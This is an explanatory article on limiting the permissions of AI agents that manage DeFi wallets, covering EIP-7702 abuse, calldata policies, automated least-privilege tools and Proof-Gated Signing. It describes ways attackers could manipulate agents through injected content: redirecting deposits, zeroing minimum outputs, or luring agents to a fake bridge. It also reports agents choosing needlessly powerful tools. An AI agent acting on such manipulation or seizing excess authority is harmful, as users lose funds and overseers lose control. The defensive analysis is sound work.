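Qi and colleagues say that serial numbers don't meaningfully contain this attack, but the victim's number in their test was 0 on all three chains. EIP-7702 requires the signed number to match the account's current number on the chain where the authorisation is used. If a user signs number 57, the authorisation fails on a chain where the account is at 12, though it may become valid there once the account reaches 57. It can never work on a chain where the account is already past 57. New accounts are the most exposed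 because they start at 0 on every chain, but naming a single chain in the authorisation avoids the problem.

### How many authorisations are malicious

Qi and colleagues also analysed more than 150,000 authorisation and execution transactions from major Ethereum-compatible chains, involving over 26,000 addresses they classed as victims. They combined these with public statistics from Dune Analytics and grouped the attached contracts by label. Contract families linked to crime received nearly half of all authorisations. They did not report a total count of malicious authorisations.

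Huang and colleagues examined 3,664,166 authorisation transactions on seven chains up to 15 July 2025. They used software to look for contracts that automatically forward incoming assets, and two researchers independently reviewed each contract it flagged. They confirmed 793 malicious contracts of this kind, which had received 2,322,548 authorisations, or 63% of the total.

These figures don't show that phishing deceived millions of people, because an attacker who has already stolen a private key can sign an authorisation without the owner. Qi and colleagues count phishing and key theft as the same attack. Huang and colleagues assume that attackers don't have victims' keys, but they can't confirm this from their count, and they found that some attackers had attached malicious code to their own accounts as a test. They put total losses at about $2.36 million, roughly a dollar per malicious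 authorisation, so most of the accounts probably held almost nothing. Thieves may have attached the code anyway to catch any money that later reached an account whose key had leaked.

Qi and colleagues report that one victim lost over 3,300 ETH, or about $10 million at $3,000 per ETH. That is more than four times the total loss in the other study, which covers an earlier period. The figure is also hard to reconcile with their finding that the worst contracts each took just over 400 ETH, unless the victim's money left through at least eight contracts. There is strong evidence that attackers use EIP-7702 heavily, but much weaker evidence of how much they have stolen.

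### Whether users can judge a request

*What I Sign Is Not What I See* (Qin and Duan, 2026) reports three studies of how people read wallet prompts. In a survey of 50 people, most of them experienced, 78% said they check the token amount and 71% the recipient's address. They rarely checked the expiry time, although they rated it fairly easy to understand. People could therefore approve a grant with no end date even if they would know what a missing date means.

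Qin and Duan then showed 30 people eight simulated MetaMask prompts and asked whether they would sign. Participants rated the risk of each from 1 to 5.

| Request | Would sign | Average perceived risk |
|---|---|---|
| Vote in an organisation | 70.0% | 2.00 |
| Create a digital collectible | 60.0% | 2.87 |
| Log in to a marketplace | 46.7% | 3.27 |
| Limited token approval | 43.3% | 2.93 |
| Suspicious contract | 43.3% | 2.90 |
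| Unlimited token approval | 40.0% | 4.33 |
| Phishing message | 40.0% | 3.10 |
| Move tokens to another chain | 23.3% | 3.38 |

Participants recognised that an unlimited approval was risky, but 12 of the 30 would have signed it, and 13 would have signed the limited one. They also rated the suspicious contract as slightly less risky than the limited approval. With so few participants, small differences in the table mean little. Still, they accepted the phishing message more often than the transfer between chains, so their general caution didn't protect them from the more dangerous request.

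Better displays can help users judge permission requests. In the largest study, 64 people used a copy of MetaMask's normal prompt and 64 used a version with a plain-language summary and coloured risk warnings. The second group identified risky requests more accurately, felt more confident and reported less mental effort. The study didn't test the summary and the warnings separately, so some people may have obeyed a red label without understanding the request. Participants also had no money at stake. None of the prompts tested was an ERC-7715 budget or an EIP-7702 authorisation.

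The display for an agent's budget should start with the worst the agent could do. In the ether example, it might say, "This agent can send 10 USDC a day to any address for 30 days, up to 300 USDC in total. It does not have to buy ETH." A missing expiry or maximum should appear as "no end date" or "no total limit", because users may not notice a blank field. For a stream, a daily amount is easier to judge than a rate per second.

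The wallet's prompt should also show permissions the user has already granted. Separate budgets add up, so showing only the newest request would understate the risk.

### One broad consent or many narrow ones

Suppose an agent needs up to 3,000 USDC over 30 days. If the user approves the full amount at once, an attacker could take all of it on the first day. If the user instead approves 100 USDC each morning, the attacker could take at most 100 USDC before needing another approval.

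This protection depends on the user reading the thirtieth request as carefully as the first. Qin and Duan cite earlier research on a "compliance budget", the idea that security decisions draw on a limited supply of attention. Frequent prompts also give an attacker more opportunities. If a user has a 40% chance of signing each malicious request, as in the phishing task, and the decisions are independent, the chance of signing at least one of five is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. Real decisions aren't independent, since a user who spots one trick may spot the next, but tired users may become less careful.

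A user can grant a narrow permission with a single approval. For example, a budget of 100 USDC a day that expires after 30 days permits the same total as 30 daily approvals of 100 USDC each. The user makes only one decision and can take time over it, but loses the chance to refuse each day, so an attacker who goes unnoticed can keep taking 100 USDC a day until the permission expires.

Grouping related permissions in one prompt also makes dangerous combinations easier to see, such as permission to withdraw from Aave combined with permission to exchange tokens. ERC-7715 lets an application send several permission requests at once, so a wallet could show their combined effect before the user agrees to any of them.

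Most DeFi agents should therefore request consent once for a narrowly limited task, and again only when they need more authority, such as another token, a higher limit or a later expiry. The wallet should still initiate the EIP-7702 authorisation as a separate decision. If a prompt combined it with a budget of 10 USDC a day, the small amount could distract the user from a choice that affects the entire account.

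## Writing the smallest policy for a task across several protocols

Suppose a user wants an agent to keep up to 50,000 USDC in Aave or in an ERC-4626 vault, whichever pays more. Both also pay small rewards in another token, which the agent should sell for USDC through a router, a contract that carries out trades on Uniswap. The task needs seven kinds of contract call. Each has an input that could send the money to someone else, so the policy has to fix that input's value.

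| Contract | Function | Input that could redirect value | First byte | Permitted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USDC | approve(spender, amount) | spender | 4 | Aave's pool or the vault |
| Reward token | approve(spender, amount) | spender | 4 | The Uniswap router |
| Aave's pool | supply(asset, amount, onBehalfOf, referralCode) | onBehalfOf | 68 | The user's account |
| Aave's pool | withdraw(asset, amount, to) | to | 68 | The user's account |
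| Vault | deposit(assets, receiver) | receiver | 36 | The user's account |
| Vault | redeem(shares, receiver, owner) | receiver | 36 | The user's account |
| Uniswap router | exactInputSingle(tokenIn, tokenOut, fee, recipient, and further inputs) | recipient | 100 | The user's account |

The risk in the `supply` function is easy to overlook because the money goes to a well-known protocol. According to Aave's documentation for its pool contract, the `onBehalfOf` address receives the deposit receipts, and only that address can withdraw the deposit. An attacker could have the agent deposit 50,000 USDC in the genuine Aave pool with the attacker's address as `onBehalfOf`, then immediately withdraw the money.

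The table assumes that the rewards arrive in the user's account automatically. If the agent has to claim them, the policy must allow an eighth call, and that call may have its own recipient parameter.

### Finding the position of an input

A calldata rule can require a specific value for any fixed-length input by its position, such as the recipient at byte 68 in a call to Aave's withdraw function. The four-byte selector comes first, so input number n starts at byte 4 + 32 × (n − 1), counting bytes from zero.

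Uniswap's function takes its inputs as one group. Because every item in the group has a fixed length, the encoding places them in order as if they were separate inputs. The two tokens and the fee come first, followed by the recipient at byte 100, so one rule covering bytes 4 to 131 can fix all four. The fee matters because Uniswap can have several pools for the same two tokens, and the fee selects which one is used. An attacker could set up a pool with very little money in it and a terrible price.

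The policy should also require the asset to be USDC in both Aave calls, and the owner to be the user's account in the vault's redeem function. The owner argument comes right after the receiver, so one rule can restrict both.

The same input can be in a different position in each function. Aave's onBehalfOf is the third input of supply, the fourth of repay and the fifth of borrow, so it starts at byte 68, 100 or 132. If a developer copied the rule for supply to repay, every legitimate repayment would fail, because byte 68 of that call holds the interest rate mode. Leaving the input unrestricted would be worse, because Aave lets anyone repay any borrower's debt, so an attacker could use the user's USDC to pay off the attacker's own loan.

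Input positions also differ between versions of a contract. Uniswap's original version 3 router has a deadline between the recipient and the amount to sell. A later router omits the deadline, which moves the amount from byte 164 to byte 132. On some rollups (cheaper networks built on top of Ethereum), Aave offers a version of supply that credits the caller and packs all its inputs into a single 32-byte value, so there is no byte 68 to check.

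Whoever writes the rule should therefore compare each signature with the published source code for that exact address and chain. They should also test that a call succeeds with the user's address as the recipient and reverts when only the recipient is changed to a stranger's address.

An agent might not build the calldata itself. MetaMask's *lend and borrow aave*, a guide for agents, tells the agent to request a ready-made transaction from Aave's servers and confirm the recipient, amount, token and chain before sending it. If someone tampers with that transaction and the agent misses the change, a rule in the account can still reject it.

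### Thirty permitted pairs for a task that needs seven

The task involves five contracts and six functions. A policy that lists contracts and functions separately permits all 30 combinations, although the task needs only seven.

Of the 23 extra pairs, 22 would normally fail because the contract doesn't have the function. USDC, for example, has no supply function. The count of 30 therefore makes the policy look worse than it is. But as explained earlier, the remaining pair, approve on the vault, would let an attacker take all the user's shares, which here could be worth up to 50,000 USDC.

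With MetaMask's caveats, a separate delegation for each call avoids the extra pairs. The task then needs eight delegations, because a calldata caveat accepts only one value and USDC's approve function has two legitimate spenders.

The Zodiac Roles Modifier, a contract that checks calls before a smart account carries them out, instead groups the rules by contract. According to Zodiac Wiki's *Zodiac Roles Modifier*, an administrator creates a role, assigns it to an address such as the agent's, and sets the contracts, functions and input values that the role permits. The policy has an entry for each of the seven pairs, and the entry for USDC's approve function can require the spender to be Aave's pool or the vault.

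*Conditions*, by the module's developer Gnosis Guild, describes each rule as a tree of conditions. The module decodes the calldata as it works through the tree, so it can follow pointers to variable-length inputs, which are unsafe to check at fixed byte positions. One example permits swaps between DAI and WETH, a token that represents ether, on the exchange Balancer. The module's EqualToAvatar check requires both the sender and the recipient to be the user's account. A rule that checks fixed byte positions could reliably restrict the recipient in that call but not the tokens, because the token addresses are behind a pointer.

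In Zodiac Roles, functions can also share an allowance, so a single limit of 50,000 USDC can cover deposits to both Aave and the vault. Separate delegations with a limit of 50,000 USDC each would allow deposits of up to 100,000 in total. The module reduces the allowance only if the call succeeds, so a failed deposit doesn't count against the limit.

Separate delegations are easier to review and to cancel individually, and they suit a task with two or three calls. A role is better for seven calls with shared limits because the user can inspect and change the whole policy in one place. However, a role's conditions are more complicated than a byte comparison, and a mistake in a role affects every agent that holds it.

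### Limits on the amount

If the policy enforces "up to 50,000" with a total limit of 50,000 USDC on deposits, the first deposit uses the whole limit. When the vault's rate overtakes Aave's, the agent can withdraw the money but can't deposit it again. To permit one full move a month for a year, the limit would have to be 650,000 USDC, counting the first deposit, and the agent could then also deposit any other USDC in the account.

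The difficulty is that such a limit adds up the agent's deposits without subtracting its withdrawals. A limit on net deposits would need custom code, because Gnosis Guild's list of conditions has one that consumes an allowance but none that restores it when money comes back.

A simpler solution is to use a separate smart account for this task. If the user puts only 50,000 USDC in it, the agent can't deposit more than that plus any earnings, so the policy doesn't need to cap the total.

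A limit on the number of deposits is still useful. Suppose the vault charges a 0.1% withdrawal fee. Moving 50,000 USDC in and out costs 50 USDC, and an attacker who made the agent do this a hundred times would cost the user about 4,760 USDC without sending any of the money elsewhere. A limit of four vault deposits a week would keep the cost to about 200 USDC a week. The policy shouldn't cap the number of withdrawals to the user's own account, because the agent may need to leave a failing protocol quickly.

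Amount limits can also block legitimate calls. To withdraw an entire deposit, an Aave user can enter the largest number the input can hold instead of working out the balance. Cobo's *Aave V3 Lending*, a recipe for agents that use the company's wallets, recommends this. A rule that caps each withdrawal at 50,000 USDC would reject that call, and the agent might then report that Aave had frozen the money.

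### Permissions that are dangerous together

Suppose the user later allows the agent to borrow from Aave. If the policy also lets the agent swap into any token, an attacker can exchange the borrowed funds for a worthless token, as in the earlier example. The borrowing permission looks as safe as the others on its own, because Aave pays a loan to the account that requests it.

With 50,000 USDC deposited and loans of up to 75% of the deposit, the attacker could waste 37,500 USDC this way, and the debt would also put the remaining collateral at risk. If a debt grows too large relative to the deposit, Aave lets outsiders repay it in return for the same value of collateral plus a bonus. With a 5% bonus, an outsider who repaid the full debt would take 39,375 USDC of the deposit and leave the user with 10,625.

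The restrictions on the swap's tokens prevent this attack, since the agent can only sell the reward token for USDC. But borrowing is still unsafe if Aave also lends the reward token, because the attacker can have the agent borrow it and sell it through a pool whose price the attacker has pushed down. The simplest protection is to leave borrow out of the policy, because the task doesn't need it.

A flash loan must be repaid within the same transaction, but Aave's flashLoan function also has a mode that leaves a debt instead. A separate input specifies the contract that receives the money. If the policy allowed every function in Aave's pool, an attacker could use flashLoan alone to send up to 37,500 USDC to their own contract and leave the user with the debt.

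Two agents can also create such a combination if one is allowed to borrow and the other to swap from the same account. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) studies this problem in companies, where permissions spread over several agents can combine across departments. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan proposes explicit prohibitions on combinations of permissions.

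A DeFi wallet could apply a similar rule when the user grants a permission. Checking each transaction separately would be too late, because borrowing and swapping can each look legitimate. The wallet would need a list of every permission on the account, including old token approvals and grants to other agents.

### Functions that hide other calls

Many contracts, including Uniswap's version 3 routers, have a multicall function, which takes a list of encoded calls and runs them one after another. If a policy permits multicall and checks only the outer function, an attacker can include a swap that names their own address as the recipient. The policy must either decode and check every inner call or not permit multicall.

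Universal routers are harder to restrict. Uniswap's version has an `execute` function that takes a string of one-byte commands and a separate set of inputs for each. One command may swap tokens and another may transfer them, and the recipient's position in the inputs depends on the command. A rule that permits `execute` by name alone therefore doesn't limit which commands the agent can run or who receives the tokens.

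For this task, the older single-swap function is a better choice than the universal router, even if the router finds better prices, because a short rule can restrict the swap's recipient to one address. If the rewards are worth 200 USDC a month and the simple route costs an extra 0.5%, the user pays an extra 1 USDC a month.

The policy should also refuse delegatecall, an instruction that runs another contract's code with the account's authority. A malicious contract run this way can transfer everything the account holds, whereas one reached by an ordinary call can take only what the account has sent or approved. Some smart accounts group calls by making a delegatecall to a helper contract. For these accounts, the policy has to allow only that exact helper and check each call in the group.

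Upgradeable contracts, such as Aave's pool, create a different problem because the code behind an address can change. Users call a proxy, a contract that passes each call on to the current version of the code. After an upgrade, the address and function selectors in the policy still match, but a function may behave differently. An upgrade can also add a function that the contract lacked, so some of the 22 harmless pairs could start to work.

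A custom condition in Zodiac Roles could check that the proxy still points to the version the user reviewed. Every routine upgrade would then stop the agent until someone updated the policy. The condition should apply only to deposits, so that the agent can still withdraw money after a suspicious upgrade if the new code allows it.

### Other chains and bridges

A contract on Ethereum can't read a spending counter on another blockchain. If the user sets the same 50,000 USDC limit on three chains and has enough money on each, the agent can deposit 150,000 in total. To keep the total at 50,000, the user has to divide the limit among the chains in advance, for example into 30,000, 15,000 and 5,000. If the best rate then appears on the third chain, the agent can use only 5,000 USDC there.

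Moving money between chains requires a bridge. In a typical transfer, the agent approves the bridge on the first chain and calls its deposit function with a destination chain and a recipient. The bridge takes the tokens at once and releases tokens to the recipient on the other chain later, sometimes after many minutes. A policy on the first chain can check the request but not whether the money arrives.

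The recipient therefore needs the same protection as in the other calls, although a bridge may encode it differently. Using the same address on both chains isn't always safe, because a smart account may not exist yet at that address on the destination chain. An ordinary account doesn't have this problem, since its private key works on every Ethereum-compatible chain.

While money is crossing a bridge, it doesn't appear in the balance on either chain. If an agent has sent 20,000 of its 50,000 USDC through a bridge, it may count only 30,000 and deposit another 20,000 from the user's savings to make up the difference. When the transfer arrives, it will have 70,000 in use. To prevent this, the policy or the agent's software has to count transfers in progress.

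Algithami reports that bridges concentrate risk and are frequent targets for attackers. Bridges also give attackers a believable pretext for deceiving an agent. In *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026), two Claude models operating a test wallet proposed deposits to a fake bridge that appeared in documentation, and a list of permitted contracts blocked the deposits.

The agent's policy for a task like this one should probably leave out bridges. A user who moves money between chains a few times a year can do it by hand and give the agent a separate policy on each chain.

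### Who writes the policy

Most users can't write rules about specific positions in a transaction's calldata, such as byte 68, and most agent software doesn't do it for them. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common frameworks for building agents and found that they could control which tools an agent had, but by default did not check whether the values in each call were authorised. For example, a framework might let a developer switch off a payment tool, but if the tool is on, the framework doesn't check by default whom the agent pays.

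Developers may turn to a wallet company's existing instructions, which are useful for addresses and signatures but serve many tasks at once. Cobo's recipe lists Aave's pool and the token contract as targets, and it includes borrow and repay, which this task does not need. It also sets onBehalfOf to the agent's address, which is correct if the agent's own wallet holds the money. If the agent instead acts through a delegation from the user's account, the same setting would give the user's deposit to the agent.

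A wallet developer who knows the protocols could instead write one template for moving USDC between Aave and a vault, and have others review it. The user would choose the vault, the amount and the expiry date, and the wallet would fill in the user's address as the recipient wherever money could leave. Each protocol takes work to add, but thousands of users can use the same template, so any mistake in it would be in all of their policies.

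The review should include ordinary transactions as well as attacks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends measuring false denials and the burden on users along with the number of attacks a system prevents. If a template blocks every attack but also rejects a full withdrawal, frustrated users may replace it with a broad permission.

### Deriving permissions automatically

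Researchers have also tried to derive the policy from the user's request. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes rules for the task, such as "send Slack messages only to Alice". Conventional software checks every tool call against the rules and blocks any they don't permit.

The model can propose changes to the policy as the agent learns more. If the new policy permits only calls that the current one already permits, the software adopts it automatically. Otherwise, the change needs approval. The two policies are compared by an SMT solver, a program that can prove whether logical conditions hold for all possible values.

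For the USDC task, the model might begin with a rule that the spender must be Aave's pool or the vault. If an attacker's web page later leads the model to add a third address, the solver detects that the rule has become broader. The attacker also has to get the change approved, so the protection depends on who or what approves it.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. On another benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. These tests used the weakest setting, which approves every expansion of the policy automatically. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded, and only 6% of policy updates needed approval. Most of the tests used GPT-4o,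 so the exact rates may not hold for today's much newer models.

The solver compares individual calls, so it doesn't assess what they can do together. It would flag adding borrow to a policy that already permits swaps, but the person approving the change would still have to notice the danger of combining them. Progent also doesn't stop attacks that stay within the task. If the policy allows two vaults, an attacker can mislead the agent into choosing the worse one.

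Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, use a solver to choose the permissions themselves. Services such as Gmail and Slack group their functions into permissions called scopes, and several scopes may allow the same function. Given the agent's plan, MiniScope chooses the scopes that minimise

Σ cost(v) × x(v),

where x(v) is 1 if the user grants scope v and 0 if not, and every call in the plan must be covered by at least one granted scope. The cost of a scope is the number of functions it allows.

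Zhu and colleagues compared MiniScope with asking a language model to choose the scopes, using artificial requests for ten office, storage and messaging services. Commercial models found the smallest set 70–83% of the time, and open models 20–34%. On average, the scopes the models chose allowed 1.03 to 2.19 times as many functions as the smallest set. Existing products also requested more access than they needed. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permission for 50 functions when its tools needed 32. MiniScope added only 1–6% to the running time, but in a simulation of three months of Gmail use, people had to confirm 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were.

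Neither evaluation included a DeFi protocol, and MiniScope would need a major addition because it doesn't cover attacks that repeat a permitted call with different inputs. For the USDC task, it could find the seven functions but wouldn't restrict any addresses, so an attacker could still take the full 50,000 USDC. Its solver also works from a plan the agent submits. If an attacker has changed the plan, MiniScope finds the smallest permissions for the attacker's task and relies on the user to refuse them.

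There may also be no single smallest policy. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines this possibility and notes that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether their solution is unique. On Aave, for example, an agent could do the task with either `supply`, which relies on an earlier token approval, or `supplyWithPermit`, which takes a signed permit. Neither policy contains the other. Counting the functions each policy allows wouldn't settle the choice, but `supply` is safer because the agent doesn't need to be able to sign permits.

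*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) derives permissions before the agent reads anything, to keep attackers from influencing them. A model writes the permissions using only the system's instructions, the user's request and a catalogue of tools. It restricts a tool input only if the request determines its value, and leaves open anything the agent will look up later. This works well if the user names the vault, but if the user asks for "the best safe vault", the permissions leave open the vault's address, which an attacker would want to change.

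A model can also write a policy that is both too narrow and too broad. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) describes a study in which leading models left out permissions a task needed and granted others it didn't use. Telling the model to be stricter wouldn't fix both errors.

*DeFiFlowBench* (Kumar, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tested generated plans for DeFi but not wallet permissions. It asked two small models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 mini, to turn requests such as "swap 1 ETH to USDC" into complete workflows, then simulated the resulting trades on a local blockchain. For 75 requests, three ordinary ways of prompting each model produced between 14 and 19 trades that moved the market price by more than 5%, which the benchmark counted as unsafe. Software that added missing protections reduced this to zero.

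That software fills gaps but doesn't correct values the model has already chosen. For example, it sets the user as the recipient of a bridge transfer only if the model names nobody, so an attacker could bypass the default by getting the model to name a recipient. A policy needs a fixed requirement that the recipient is the user, which no generated value can override. Progent's permanent rules, which take priority over the ones written for each task, could enforce this. A wallet developer could put the address restrictions in those permanent rules and let a model choose only among approved vaults.

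### New opportunities outside the policy

Critics can reasonably object that narrow policies remove much of what makes an agent useful. If an agent is limited to a fixed list of vaults that pay 5%, it can't use a new one that offers 9%. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) acknowledges that controls on the blockchain can be rigid and expensive. It recommends putting hard limits, such as spending caps and lists of approved counterparties, close to the wallet and having software elsewhere judge whether a counterparty is suitable.

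The cost of waiting is often small, however. An extra 4% a year on 50,000 USDC is about 38 USDC a week. Suppose reviewing a new vault takes a week and catches one fraudulent vault, which would have taken the whole deposit, in every 1,000 reviewed. Skipping the review would then earn an extra 38 USDC but lose an average of 50 USDC to fraud. The case for waiting is weaker when an opportunity lasts only minutes or reviews rarely find anything.

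A narrow policy can also change regularly. An outside firm, karpatkey, uses Zodiac Roles to manage the endowment of the organisation behind the Ethereum Name Service (ENS). According to ENS's *Roles Modifier V2 Migration & Updates to Endowment Permissions*, the firm can carry out only transactions that fit a policy approved by a vote. *Endowment permissions to karpatkey*, by coltron.eth, sets out the eighth update, which lets the firm trade two more tokens and claim rewards from another protocol, and removes permissions it no longer needs. The manager is a firm of people, not an AI agent, but the arrangement shows a fund can adopt new investments without giving its manager open-ended authority.

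*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) argues that useful agents need authority that can change, and that more consequential changes should be harder to make. The agent shouldn't decide for itself how much authority it needs. The paper cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of cases.

For short-lived opportunities, the user could give the agent a second account with 1,000 USDC and few restrictions. The agent could try new protocols there immediately, and that account could lose at most 1,000 USDC plus any later gains. If a new vault proved worthwhile, the user could review it and then add it to the policy for the 50,000 USDC. The two accounts should have separate keys and no permission to draw on each other, since an agent that could refill the small account from the large one would put all 51,000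 USDC at risk.

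## Limits on the result of a transaction

The policy for moving 50,000 USDC between Aave and a vault fixes the recipient in every call but doesn't limit how little the user can get in return. The agent could sell reward tokens worth 200 USDC for 2 USDC without breaking any rule.

Rules about a call's inputs can't prevent the user from losing too much, because the result also depends on the blockchain's state when the call executes. Something has to check the result at that point and cancel the transaction if the loss is too large.

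### State drift

A wallet's simulation of a transaction shows what would happen if the transaction executed immediately. The transaction executes seconds or minutes later, and prices, fees or contract code may change in between. *Proof-Gated Signing*, by the independent researcher Bravish Ghosh, calls this state drift. An attacker can also cause it.

The most familiar example is a sandwich attack. Each purchase from an exchange's pool raises the price for the next buyer. As *The Walls Have Ears* (2025) explains, an attacker watches pending transactions for a suitable purchase, pays a higher fee to buy the same token just before it, and sells just after it. *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) describes a trader who offered 0.83 ETH for a token called RATO in May 2025, which would have bought 167.1 million RATO. An attacker first bought 319.5 million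 RATO, so the trader got only 157.4 million, or 5.8% less. The attacker then sold its RATO and made about $128 before costs. A simulation run before the attacker's purchase would have shown the trader receiving 167.1 million.

Sending a transaction privately to the people who assemble blocks hides it from most, but not all, of these attackers. *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) confirmed 2,932 sandwich attacks on private transactions in November and December 2024, which cost the victims about $409,000. *No Place to Hide* (2026) counted 195 bots attacking public transactions on Ethereum and only seven, all run by one entity, attacking protected ones. Rollups with private queues are even safer. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (Gogol, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) found that most apparent sandwiches on these rollups were false positives and that the median attack lost money.

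Contracts can also cause drift. After the wallet simulates a trade, the administrator of an upgradeable pool can replace the pool's code with code that takes the user's tokens. Some tokens deduct a fee from every transfer, and the owner of the token contract may be able to raise it. If the fee rises from 1% to 60% before an agent sells 1,000 tokens, only 400 reach the pool and the agent is paid only for those.

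Attackers have already exploited this drift. Scam Sniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* describes a phishing site that offered a small payment of ether. The victim's wallet simulated the claim and showed a tiny gain. The attackers then changed the contract's state, the victim signed about 30 seconds later, and the transaction took 143.45 ETH, worth about $461,000. *WalletProbe* tested the ten wallet extensions that offered simulations and found that front-running could make the preview wrong in all of them, because they simulated each transaction in isolation.

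### What a minimum output protects

Most exchanges let the sender of a swap set a minimum output. If the quoted amount is q and the sender accepts a shortfall of t, called the slippage tolerance, the minimum is q × (1 − t). The swap reverts if it would deliver less. With a tolerance of 1%, the RATO trader's minimum would have been 165.4 million. The sandwich would have made the purchase fail, and the trader would have lost only the fee.

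A low slippage tolerance causes more trades to fail when prices are moving, while a high one lets an attacker take more value from the trade. The main weakness for an agent is that it usually sets the minimum output itself, so an attacker who misleads it can get it to enter zero. A calldata rule can fix the recipient because the right address never changes, but the minimum is harder to fix because the right value is different for every trade. A balance-change caveat has the same problem if the user has to choose the amount when signing the delegation.

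A minimum output also gives little protection if it is based on a bad quote. In March 2026 a user swapped $50.4 million of a dollar token deposited in Aave for about $36,000 worth of deposited AAVE, the protocol's own token. According to The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems* (2026), an outdated gas limit had made the trading service CoW Swap reject better quotes, although even those would have lost about 90%. CoW Swap set the limit price from the one quote that passed, for about 329 AAVE. DeFi Rate's *A $50M Lesson* quotes an Aave engineer who said the slippage tolerance was 1.21% and the user received 0.7% more than the agreed terms. The swap therefore passed the minimum-output check. Aave responded by blocking swaps with a price impact above 25% by default, a limit that a bad quote alone can't loosen.

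A minimum output covers one token in one swap. If the agent adds a transfer of 500 USDC to an attacker in the same batch, the swap can still meet its minimum. The exchange's contract normally checks the minimum, so a malicious contract used in its place can skip the check. A minimum output also can't protect a payment, because a payment has no output.

### How Proof-Gated Signing works

Proof-Gated Signing limits the result for the whole account. It uses a smart account and a separate program, the guard, which has sole use of the signing key. The agent can only propose transactions.

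1. The agent proposes a batch of calls.
2. The guard runs the batch on a local copy of the blockchain. It records changes in balances, leftover allowances, payments to outside accounts, and changes in the ownership of contracts that the user's account owns.
3. The guard refuses the batch if it breaks a fixed rule. Externally owned accounts can receive value only if they are on a list of payees, and only up to a cap. Untrusted spenders can't keep an allowance, contracts must keep their owner, and tokens without a known price can't enter or leave the account.
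4. A solver, the same type of program that Progent uses to compare policies, searches for prices within 0.5% of the current ones that would make the loss too large. If it finds any, the guard refuses the batch and gives those prices to the agent as the reason.
5. The guard turns the simulated result into conditions. The account can't pay out more than it did in the simulation and must receive at least 99% of what it received there. The other balances that the guard tracks can't fall. The solver has to prove that every result within these conditions keeps the loss acceptable. If the 1% leeway makes that impossible, the guard tries again with none, and refuses the batch if the proof still fails.
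6. The guard signs a transaction that contains both the calls and the conditions. The account records the relevant balances, makes the calls and checks the result. If any condition fails, everything reverts.

The calls and the final checks are in one transaction, so another transaction can't change anything between them. If the blockchain's state changes before the transaction runs, either the result still meets the conditions or the transaction fails.

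### The value policy and session budget

The loss from one transaction is acceptable if

L ≤ sV + f.

Here V is the value leaving the account, not counting payments to approved payees. L is the value leaving minus the value arriving, again without those payments. The user chooses s, the share of V that the transaction may lose, and f, a fixed dollar amount added to that share. For each asset a, let Δ(a) be the change in the account's balance, π(a) the amount credited as approved payments, and p(a) the price. Then

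L = −Σ (Δ(a) + π(a)) × p(a)

V = Σ (max(−Δ(a), 0) − π(a)) × p(a).

With the paper's settings of s = 3% and f = $25, a $10,000 swap may lose up to 0.03 × $10,000 + $25 = $325. A payment of 5,000 USDC to an approved payee counts as no loss if the payee receives the full amount.

The allowance for price errors makes the limit stricter. The guard has to allow for the USDC sold being worth 0.5% more than quoted and the ether bought being worth 0.5% less, so a $10,000 swap passes only if its loss at the quoted prices is at most about $228.

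Suppose the agent sells 10,000 USDC for 3.3 WETH when WETH is priced at $3,000. The expected loss is $100, and the policy permits it with the 1% leeway. The guard signs the swap on the condition that at least 3.267 WETH arrives. If a sandwich attack would reduce the amount to 3.1 WETH, the swap reverts. An attacker who reduces it to exactly 3.267 WETH costs the user another $99, so the leeway also limits what an attacker can take.

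The fixed amount, f, matters more for small trades. A sale of rewards worth 200 USDC may lose up to $31, or more than 15%. For the Aave and vault task, a user could set f at $2 and reduce the allowed loss to $8, though ordinary trading costs would then block some very small sales.

An attacker can still repeat a permitted loss, so the guard also applies a session budget. It blocks any transaction whose possible loss, added to the losses so far, would exceed that budget. With a budget of $5,000 and exact prices, the guard would allow 33 swaps that lose $150 each, for a total of $4,950, and block the next. With an allowance for price errors, it would start blocking swaps slightly sooner.

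The budget applies separately to each session. If an attacker can get the agent to start a new session every day, the possible loss over 30 days is $150,000. The user therefore needs to control when the budget resets, or set a second limit for the whole period.

### The test of 260 scenarios

Ghosh tested the method on a local blockchain with simplified exchanges and a wallet that held about $1.85 million. The tests covered 14 types of attack and 12 types of ordinary task, with ten versions of each. An attack counted as harmful if it sent value to the attacker, destroyed value, or changed the ownership of the user's vault, whether or not it broke the policy.

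| Defence | Harmful scenarios prevented | Ordinary tasks completed | Total value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | $12.18 million |
| List of permitted contracts, functions and recipients | 71.4% | 83.3% | $558,000 |
| Simulation and value policy, with no check at execution | 57.9% | 97.5% | $855,000 |
| Full method | 93.6% | 97.5% | $42,000 |

Ghosh designed both the defence and the tests, and cautions that the percentages do not estimate how well the method would stop real attacks. A rerun of all 1,300 combinations of scenario and defence gave identical results, which shows that the test is repeatable but not that it is representative. The results for each type of attack are more useful because they show which checks stop which attacks.

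Fifty of the 140 harmful scenarios involved state drift. Simulation alone missed all 50, although it accurately described the state when it ran. The list of permitted contracts missed 40 because those attacks used contracts on the list. The full method stopped the attacker from gaining in all 50 scenarios. In 40 of them, a condition failed and the transaction reverted.

In the other ten, the attacker read the conditions in the pending transaction and looked for a sandwich attack that would stay just within them. No profitable attack existed, so the swaps executed normally. The pool charged 0.3% on both the attacker's purchase and sale, which made the allowed 1% shortfall too small to exploit. Without protection, the same attacker made between $13,300 and $32,300 per swap. Lower pool fees or a larger allowed shortfall could make the attack profitable again.

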